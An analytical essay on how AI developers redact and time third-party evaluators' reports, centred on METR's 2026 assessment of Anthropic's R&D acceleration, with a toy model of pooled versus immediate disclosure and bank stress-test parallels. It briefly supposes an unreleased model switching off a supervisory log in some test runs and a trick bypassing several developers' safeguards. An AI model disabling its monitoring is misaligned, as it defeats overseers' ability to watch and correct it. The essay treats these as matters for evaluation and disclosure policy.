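METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how a broad right to redact can affect a report. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up the company's work on new models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

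METR's list of what it saw, quoted by Mowshowitz, includes test scores for internal models, figures on computing power and training efficiency, staff numbers, surveys, and internal documents about research done by AI. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff, but the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic refused a small number of requests for data. According to The Indian Express, METR described its pipeline of information as "relatively narrow".

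The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That estimate includes the scores of unreleased models, which outsiders couldn't have measured. The earlier estimate of 1.7, made without the latest scores, is well inside METR's interval, so the new scores are better evidence that the acceleration continued after Mythos Preview than that it was faster.

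Other choices changed the estimate more. Bot Mutiny reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative methods, and that it was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said this last figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

METR also drew on interviews and surveys, and its overall judgement was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On the 1.9 estimate, AI would have added roughly 0.7 to the earlier rate of 1. METR also saw no significant bottleneck that would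 stop progress in the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the work.

According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Most of the staff on the project came to believe in one, although NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that some disagreement remained. This change of view makes it less likely that METR just found what it expected to find. It also suggests that the internal evidence was persuasive, and most of it is missing from the public version.

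### What Anthropic took out

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

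METR wrote that, as a result, the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", given how important the questions are. Both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to fit the evidence together, and much of what Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

Despite the redactions, a reader can still judge the 1.9 figure fairly well, because the public version gives the interval and the results of other methods. The claim about bottlenecks is much harder to assess, because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. That claim matters more for the coming year, and METR itself wasn't confident in it.

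Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. In the reply that ETV Bharat reproduces, he defended the redactions on commercial and safety grounds. He argued that a full explanation of the speedup "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said it was still assessing the pros and cons. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

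His argument is strong for a training technique that a rival could copy, but weaker for a rough statement about which resource is likely to run short first, since rivals also buy chips and data and probably have their own views. Commercial and safety reasons also favour the same deletions here, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have left in something that was bad for business but posed no safety risk. METR could tell, but it had trouble describing some of the redactions clearly without revealing what they covered.

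The missing evidence bears on whether Anthropic has crossed one of its own thresholds. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading the acceleration report, writing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed. The public version doesn't include enough evidence to settle whether she is right.

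A developer can also obscure the truth without redacting anything. Anthropic's public August report put the speedup below two, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Brinsa adds that Anthropic thought its private estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public wording was defensible.

Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them in exchange for getting the report. He also supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version. If legislators kept it confidential, they could read it without exposing it to every rival.

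### Negotiations over embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that assessors should have "editorial independence". These promises were about embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access much like an employee's.

As late as 5 October, both companies were negotiating for strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke anonymously to Reuters. The companies worried that embedded staff might take trade secrets to rivals. The talks also covered having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Reuters also saw an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's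 consent.

Controlling the report's text does little to stop evaluators from leaking what they learn. An evaluator who remembers a training technique can describe it to a rival whether or not the report includes it. Supervising evaluators and limiting their ability to change employers address this risk much more directly, without withholding anything from readers.

Both companies disputed parts of the account. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

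By 8 October, talks between Anthropic and some evaluators seemed to have progressed, and a week later Anthropic announced much better terms for METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could publish without prior approval, and Anthropic could ask only for limited redactions.

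METR's November report came out three weeks after this announcement, but under older terms, and McCandlish described that work as separate from the embedded programme. METR's October review also predated the new terms. The arrangements for the two reviews and the embedded programme differ a lot.

| METR's work at Anthropic | What Anthropic could do to the text | What METR could tell readers |
|---|---|---|
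| Review of misalignment risks, published 20 October | Redact any part or veto the whole review | That Anthropic had these powers and redacted nothing |
| Assessment of acceleration, published 5 November | Redact any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
| Embedded team, announced 15 October | Redact narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture | What kind of material Anthropic removed, and whether METR thinks the removal was justified |

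The new terms might not have saved the evidence missing in November. The categories in the press reports don't include training efficiency or possible bottlenecks, but they are examples, not a complete list. A company could also interpret "model architecture" broadly. METR's right to disagree publicly with a removal may therefore be as important as the list.

Most evaluators don't have METR's terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without Anthropic's approval, while those in the lowest, including SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need its permission to publish.

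Anthropic has some reason to be careful with a firm it doesn't know. But a new evaluator is likely to be the most anxious about losing access, and it would need permission to publish a finding that might hurt its chances of promotion. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the inspectors whom regulators station in the largest banks. Those inspectors have legal authority to be there, whereas Anthropic chose METR and wrote the tiers itself. The White House accord that AI executives signed in September doesn't explain how independent evaluation should work. Evaluators have published a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI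 pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

### A narrower right to redact

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that the evaluator show its report to the developer before publication, and that the developer have a "narrowly defined right" to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control, so that nobody could remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable. It would also indicate whether any redactions were material to its conclusions. Both sides would agree on the terms before work started.

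The evaluator would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, covering the scope and main limitations of the work, the findings and the evidence for them, and any recommendations the developer hadn't yet acted on. The developer would then publish a follow-up saying which recommendations it intended to adopt. This would make it harder for the developer to ignore a finding it had tried and failed to remove.

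The paper's standard is stricter than Amodei's, which is publishing "key findings" without editorial control. The November report arguably met Amodei's standard, since METR published its main conclusions freely, but it didn't meet the paper's because readers got those conclusions without most of the evidence.

Quarterly reports would also give the developer less control over the publication date, because people would notice if one failed to appear. An agreement could add a deadline for the developer's review, such as 14 days, after which the evaluator could publish with any disputed passages blacked out and the two sides could argue about them later. METR's public report on Anthropic came out seven days after the assessment ended, which suggests that 14 days is feasible even for a long technical document.

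The paper recommends that serious or unresolved concerns go to the developer's board or a similar body, and eventually to a government if nothing else works. The same route could help with disputes over redactions, since a board member who can read the redacted and unredacted versions could at least tell whether the company had removed a secret or just something embarrassing. But shareholders might blame the board for a leak, so it would probably side with the company in doubtful cases.

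Evaluators also need access to the evidence, since a developer has no need to redact what they never see. Under the paper's proposal, the developer would give evaluators whatever they asked for unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to share with them. In the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after they pointed out gaps in the data.

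### What a redaction statement leaves out

The simplest protection for readers is a redaction statement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give a good example in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. They report that it redacted nothing, that their conclusions didn't change and that its feedback led only to minor changes. They also say that their review was fairly lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal risk report, which helps readers decide how much weight to give the review.

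METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four companies, states that none of them redacted anything important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR itself judged what was important. Its staff may honestly think that a missing figure made no difference, while a reader with other views about AI might have changed their mind after seeing it.

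A statement about redactions also doesn't cover evidence that was never included in the text. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February risk report contained no redactions that the company had asked METR to comment on. But the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey, and METR didn't review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. Someone who read only that there were no redactions to comment on might think the report contained all the evidence.

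An outside evaluator can check a developer's redactions if it gets both the redacted and unredacted versions. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, it received five passages that were missing from the public version and sent the company more than two dozen questions. Sharing the passages this way adds little confidentiality risk for the developer, because only one more organisation sees them.

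Redaction statements appear only in published reviews, so they can't show readers that a developer has vetoed a whole review. Suppose evaluators write six favourable reviews and four critical ones, and the developer vetoes three of the critical ones. The share of favourable reviews that readers see rises from 60% to 86%, and all seven published reviews can truthfully state that the developer removed nothing. There is no sign that Anthropic has used its veto this way, but readers could not tell if it had. A public list of the reviews that evaluators had started would solve most of this problem, though it would have to omit the names of unreleased models.

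Evaluators can also soften a report themselves. After the Hugging Face inquiry, METR and Redwood edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and reported that, apart from these edits and OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But Reuters reports that they admitted to readers that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. Better contract terms wouldn't remove that worry, but a law requiring outside investigations after serious incidents might, because developers could no longer respond to a harsh report by refusing the next investigation.

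### What has to survive

A developer and an evaluator could agree that a report's redactions are fair and still be left with a useless report. STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, is a reasonable starting point for deciding what to keep. Under the standard, developers should explain what a test measures, how they ran it and how the results informed their decisions.

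The March evaluator could do much of this for its unwelcome finding without revealing a secret. It could report that it gave an unreleased model 60 long software tasks, and that in 10 of them the model switched off a log used to supervise it. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 9% to 28%. The evaluator could also state what access it had, what the developer plans to do, and that the developer removed the log's name and the model's commands. If the developer won't allow the exact count, the evaluator could write "between 10% and 25% of runs", which would still be useful to an official, unlike "sometimes".

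Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, would set a higher minimum. She argues that the science of how people might lose control of AI is too immature for outsiders to accept an evaluator's verdict. Companies don't yet make standardised safety claims that an auditor could cleanly verify, she says, and there are no settled methods for testing whether a model might try to undermine human control. Until there are, she thinks people need to see the evidence and argue about it. She published this in September, six weeks before the METR report, whose readers had to rely on the evaluator's verdict instead.

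Her standard would be hard to meet for an internal model, because the best evidence is often also the most useful to a rival. But it gives a good reason to protect evidence that points in different directions. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff using its most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR estimated that the company's overall progress was only about 1.9 times the earlier rate. If Anthropic had kept the first figure and removed the second, readers would have got a much more dramatic picture of AI's effect, even though every remaining sentence was true.

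The two sides could avoid this by agreeing, before testing starts, on a short list of items that the developer can't remove, such as the main estimate, its uncertainty and any conflicting results. The developer is more likely to agree then, because it doesn't yet know which items will be embarrassing.

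## When to pool, when to wait and when to publish at once

A contract can protect a report's wording without settling whether to publish the result now, later or as part of a pool. A small model of the trade-offs helps with that choice. The model is an illustration with invented numbers in arbitrary units, and doesn't come from any published study.

### Weighing leakage against delay

Let *L* be the harm from leakage if one developer's result comes out alone and at once. Pooling leaves a share *s* of that harm, so *s* is 1 for a result published alone and 0.25 for a pool that removes three-quarters of the harm. The result also loses value to rivals as it ages. After *τ* months, publishing it would do about 37% of the original harm. Meanwhile, each month of delay costs *h*, because people keep making decisions with stale evidence. Publishing after *d* months therefore costs

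*L*·*s*·e^(−*d*/*τ*) + *h*·*d*.

Waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as it removes leakage harm faster than it adds to the cost of delay. The harm falls by (*L*·*s*/*τ*)·e^(−*d*/*τ*) a month, which is fastest at the start. Setting this equal to *h* gives the best delay:

*d* = *τ*·ln(*L*·*s*/(*h*·*τ*)).

If *L*·*s* is no more than *h*·*τ*, waiting costs more than it saves from the first day, and the best delay is zero.

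The table uses *L* = 12 and *τ* = 3. The pool has *s* = 0.25 and takes two months to assemble.

| Monthly cost of delay (*h*) | Best delay if published alone | Cost if published alone | Cost of the two-month pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 months | 7.2 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 2.1 months | 10.2 | 5.5 |
| 4 | None | 12 | 9.5 |
| 6 | None | 12 | 13.5 |

When *h* is 1, pooling is better unless the detail that readers lose, such as the developer's name and exact score, is worth more than about 3.6. The better choice changes when *h* reaches about 5.2, so at 6 it is better to publish the result without waiting for the pool.

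Pooling suits urgent results poorly, mainly because a pool takes so long to assemble. If the contributors had already agreed on terms and could publish after one month, pooling would cost 8.1 even with *h* at 6, far less than immediate publication. Developers and evaluators should therefore negotiate a pool before anyone has an urgent result.

In the model, waiting doesn't help when a secret loses its value too slowly. Suppose a report gives away a training method that would stay useful to rivals for a long time, so that *τ* is 12 months instead of 3. With *h* at 1, the best delay falls from 4.2 months to zero. The evaluator should then cut the method from the report and publish the rest.

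### A routine score

Suppose an evaluator finds that an internal model is about as capable as the trend predicted. Rivals and everyone else learn little from this, so let *L* be 3 and *h* be 0.5.

If the evaluator publishes the score alone, the loss is between 2.5 and 3 at any time in the first four months, so the score can go into the next scheduled report. A two-month pool would reduce the loss to 1.4. That is only about 1 less, so a reader who cares which company the score belongs to could reasonably prefer the named version. Briefing officials first isn't worth the trouble, since there is nothing for them to do about a trend that has continued.

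### A crossed danger threshold

Now suppose the model has crossed a threshold for hacking, where *L* is 12 and *h* is 6. Publishing everything at once results in a loss of 12.

The evaluator can do better by splitting the result into two releases. Suppose a short notice that the model has crossed the threshold accounts for 5 of the 12 units of leakage and 5 of the 6 monthly units of delay. The notice should go out immediately, for a loss of 5. The remaining detail has a leakage *L* of 7 and a monthly delay *h* of 1, so it should wait two and a half months, for a loss of 5.5. The total loss is 10.5.

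The evaluator could instead brief a government agency privately and put the result in a pool two months later. If the agency does everything the notice would have prompted, the briefing reduces *h* to 1 and the total cost to 3.5. A 10% chance that the agency leaks the result adds at most 1.2. But if the agency does nothing, *h* stays at 6 and the total cost is 14.7. The briefing is therefore better than the notice only if the agency is at least 42% likely to act. In the Belfer Center study, policymakers visibly took up about 19% of the adverse findings. Officials may respond better to a private briefing than to a published report, but it would be risky for the evaluator to rely on that.

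The evaluator can also publish a notice and give an agency the technical details on the same day. The agency can then start work at once, and everyone else will know that it has something to work on.

### A flaw that several developers share

Suppose an evaluator discovers that one trick gets around the safeguards of four developers' models. The harm from publishing stays high until the developers fix the flaw, then drops sharply.

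If *L* is 12, *h* is 2 and the fix removes 90% of the harm, publishing immediately causes a harm of 12. Waiting two months for the fix reduces the total to 1.2 + (2 × 2) = 5.2. Waiting is better if the fix takes less than 5.4 months.

This case calls for staged disclosure more clearly than the others, because the developers need to know immediately. Telling them reveals little about anyone's progress, since they all have the same problem. If a certain class of training methods causes the flaw, Shevlane and colleagues would give the developers more detail about the training than the usual high-level account.

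How long the developers take to fix the flaw depends partly on how long they are given. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models how the protected period before disclosure affects the speed and quality of a vendor's patch for ordinary software. Security researchers commonly allow about 90 days. An evaluator that promised to wait until the flaw was fixed would remove much of the pressure to fix it.

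Pooling suits the eventual public report because the finding is about all four companies, at least until one of them misses the deadline for a fix.

### A result that only one developer could have produced

Suppose three developers' best models can complete tasks that take 10 to 16 hours and the fourth's can complete tasks that take 300 hours. Everyone in the industry will guess whose model it is, so pooling might leave 90% of the harm. With *L* at 12 and *h* at 1, the total harm from a two-month pool is then 7.5. Publishing the result alone after 4.2 months is better, because it lowers the total to 7.2 and gives readers all the detail.

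Briefing officials is more useful. If it halves *h* to 0.5, the total cost falls to 4.6, though a 10% chance of a leak can add as much as 1.2. It also raises the best delay before publication from 4.2 months to 6.2, because a delay that does less harm can last longer. The public may not see this as an improvement, which is one more reason for the agreement to set a latest publication date.

A jump this large might be urgent in itself. If *h* is 4 or more, the best delay is zero, and the developer's only protection is to leave out the method.

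### Whose costs count

The formula gives a precise answer when evaluators and developers agree on *L* and *h*. They usually won't, and nobody can measure either number well enough to prove one side wrong. Suppose the developer thinks that *L* is 12 and *h* is 1, so it wants to wait 4.2 months. The evaluator thinks that leakage would do half as much harm and delay twice as much, which makes *L* 6 and *h* 2, so it wants to publish today.

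The developer also bears much of *L*, while the public bears nearly all of *h*. If the developer counts only a tenth of *h*, it will wait 11 months before publishing alone, and the total loss will be 11.4 instead of 7.2. An official who ignores *L* will publish at once, for a total loss of 12. Part of *L* also falls on the public, which suffers if rivals skip safety tests or criminals learn something useful.

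The formula also counts every month of delay as equally harmful, although missing a single deadline can cause most of the harm. An evaluator who knows the deadline should compare publishing just before it with publishing at the best later date, and ignore the monthly average.

The most serious problem with choosing release dates case by case is that the person choosing the date knows the result. A company can honestly believe that each embarrassing result needs another two months of checking. Outsiders will see the delays but not the results, and they will start to assume that the company is hiding something whenever it delays, even when the delay is innocent.

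### What happens when a bank regulator can choose

Economists have studied this problem in bank stress tests, which estimate whether banks would survive a bad recession. The regulator can publish each bank's result or keep the individual results private. If it keeps them private, investors have to judge every bank by the average.

*Transparency in the Financial System* (Bouvard, Chaigneau and de Motta, 2012) models banks that depend on short-term funding. Investors withdraw their money if they expect a bank's return to be too low. Suppose, using invented numbers, that good banks return 7%, weak banks return 1%, and investors withdraw if they expect less than 5%.

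If 80% of the banks are good, the average return is 5.8%, and investors who can't tell the banks apart leave their money in all of them. Publishing the results would make the weak fifth fail. If only half are good, the average return is 4%, and investors withdraw from every bank unless the regulator publishes the results, which saves the good half. With these numbers, the regulator should publish whenever fewer than two-thirds of the banks are good.

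That assumes investors know the share of good banks. Suppose only the regulator knows it, and investors consider every share from 0 to 100% equally likely. The best policy is to promise to publish only if the share is below a third. When the regulator stays silent, investors infer that the share is between a third and 100%. They expect an average return of 5% and leave their money where it is.

But if the true share is 20% and the regulator publishes as promised, four banks in five will fail. If it breaks the promise and says nothing, investors will take the silence as good news and every bank will survive. Investors can foresee this temptation, so silence no longer reassures them. They go back to expecting half the banks to be good and an average return of 4%, and they withdraw. Because the regulator is free to break its promise, it now has to publish every time, even in good years when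 silence would have saved the weak banks.

Bouvard, Chaigneau and de Motta (2015) note in the published version of the paper that, with other numbers, the same freedom can produce too much secrecy. The earlier version suggests that a regulator may have to rely on an independent body and a policy that doesn't vary with the state of the banks, though it acknowledges that a fixed policy will sometimes be wrong for the circumstances.

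An AI developer that publishes reassuring results faster than worrying ones could end up in a similar position and have to publish early even when it has a good reason to wait.

### Do the bank models support pooling?

The papers on bank disclosure support pooling AI results less than they support fixing the release policy in advance. The main difficulty is that a bank pool shields weak banks from investors, while an AI capability pool mostly shields the strongest developer from rivals. Publishing a bank's bad result can also cause the failure it points to, whereas publishing an AI model's score doesn't make the model more dangerous.

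The bank models also differ on when to pool. Bouvard and colleagues would pool results in good times and report them bank by bank in a crisis. Orlov, Zryumov and Skrzypacz, in *Design of Macro-prudential Stress Tests*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Their regulator pools information when the risk to the whole system is high, but it also sets how much capital banks must hold. A regulator that can order every bank to take precautions has less need to tell investors which banks are weak. By the same reasoning, a government that could require safeguards from all AI developers could pool more of their results than one that depended on public pressure.

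Goldstein and Leitner (2013), in *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure*, find that partial pooling can be useful. In their model, banks can insure each other against shocks, but in bad times this requires some disclosure. The regulator gives a high score to all the strong banks and to as many weak ones as it can without the group's average capital falling below the required level. For example, if banks need capital of 10 and five of them have 13, 11, 8, 8 and 5, the first four average 10 and can share a high score. The fifth gets a low score.

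Doing this with AI safeguards would be a mistake, because criminals would look for the weakest model in the high-scoring group. But another of Goldstein and Leitner's results fits AI well. When banks already know their own strength, a very strong bank will join a group only if the group's average is high enough. A leading AI developer also knows its own result and has the most to lose from a pool, so it may refuse terms that suit everyone else.

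A pool also needs a trusted organiser. *Rollover risk and stress test credibility* models supervisors who can bias their results but lose something by doing so, and who are more credible when they have more to lose. Supervisors with little credibility can't calm investors with a figure for the whole system, so they have to release results bank by bank. An evaluator that depends on developers for access might face the same doubts. Once an AI model is on sale, readers can compare a score published under its name with their own tests, but they can't easily check a pooled score.

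The strongest support for staged disclosure comes from *The Design of Macroprudential Stress Tests* (Orlov, Zryumov and Skrzypacz, 2023), a later version of the work on capital requirements. It finds that a sequence of tests does better than a single one. Under conditions it describes as natural, the best sequence first strengthens the banks as a precaution, then runs a test that only the weak ones fail. The paper compares this with the American bank rescue of 2008 and the stress tests of 2009. For the shared flaw, the equivalent would be to get all four developers to add a temporary safeguard, and only then publish which of them still had the problem.

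### Fixing the rule before anyone knows the result

A publication date is easier to agree on before testing starts, as is the list of items that a developer can't redact. The rule also has to cover both good and bad results, or readers will be able to infer the result from the fact that it was published.

A fixed rule doesn't always mean more disclosure. *Optimal Stress Tests and Diversification*, a preliminary paper by Dogra and Rhee (2017), studies banks that choose whatever investments the regulator considers safe, which leaves the whole system less diversified. Revealing the results is always best once the test is over, but committing beforehand to always reveal them isn't, because it encourages this behaviour. AI developers could similarly train their systems to look good on a published test. The temptation in this model is to reveal results, while in the other it is to hide them, but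 both models support deciding in advance.

To compare some rules, suppose ten results arrive in a year, all with *L* = 12 and *τ* = 3. Eight are ordinary (*h* = 1) and two are extremely urgent (*h* = 12). The table ignores the value of any detail that pooling loses.

| Rule | Average cost per result |
|---|---|
| The developer picks each date, publishes alone and counts a tenth of *h* | 18.5 |
| The evaluator publishes everything at once | 12.0 |
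| Everything goes into a two-month pool | 7.9 |
| Everything is pooled except the two urgent results, which come out at once | 5.2 |
| The same, but someone wrongly calls four ordinary results urgent | 8.6 |

The exception for urgent results is valuable only if people don't abuse it. Each correct use saves 13.5, and each false alarm loses 8.5. With four false alarms, the rule does worse than having no exception. The exception should also cover only very urgent results. At *h* = 6, publishing at once instead of pooling saves just 1.5, so a single false alarm would cancel out five correct decisions.

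Somebody has to check claims of urgency. *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) explains why it works well to set a limit and check requests to exceed it. In the paper's model, one party is better informed than the other but always wants to spend too much. Auditing in every case is never the best policy. If checking is cheap enough, the best rule lets the better-informed party spend freely up to a limit and requires an audit beyond it to establish how much spending is justified.

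A developer is in a similar position, because it knows more about the harm from leakage and wants too much delay. It could delay publication by two months without giving reasons, but would have to show evidence to an independent reviewer to delay it further. The evaluator, who may want to publish too soon, would need the same reviewer's approval to publish early. Halac and Yared's audit reveals the truth perfectly. No reviewer could do that for *L* or *h*, but one could check simpler facts, such as whether a government decision is due next week or whether a software company is really working on a fix.

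When auditing is more expensive, it may be better to audit only requests of intermediate size. But that works only if the party that sets the rule can stick to decisions that look wasteful after the audit. If it can't, the limit with an exception is the best arrangement whenever auditing is worthwhile. AI companies often revise their voluntary policies, so this simpler rule seems safer for them.

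Governments already use such rules. Under world trade agreements, countries set tariffs freely below a negotiated cap but must justify going above it. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) analyses this arrangement with a similar model. Germany's limit on public borrowing shows how to word the exception. Halac and Yared report that until 2010 the government could exceed the limit if there was a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium", which could describe many ordinary years. The newer wording requires a natural disaster or an unusual emergency outside the government's control. Parliament must also approve the exception and a plan for reducing the debt.

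An exception for AI results could be just as specific. It might apply when a model has crossed a named danger threshold, when people outside the company need to act before the next report, or when a developer has missed the deadline for a fix. "Significant public interest" would be too vague, because an evaluator could claim it for nearly anything.

An evaluator could keep its test questions private while telling developers which abilities it tests and what score counts as a crossing. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, by Leitner and Williams, finds that banks game a stress test if the regulator reveals how it works, but that secrecy may lead them to avoid socially useful investments for fear of failing. Keeping the questions private would make it harder for developers to train for the test, and publishing the passing rule would mean they didn't have to avoid useful biology research just because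 they were unsure where the line was.

With a two-month limit, the March evaluator's result would be due by 20 May. To get the result to the government office before the rules were finished on 20 April, the evaluator would only need to show the reviewer that date and the one sentence it wanted to send. The reviewer could approve that in a day, without deciding how valuable the developer's secrets were.
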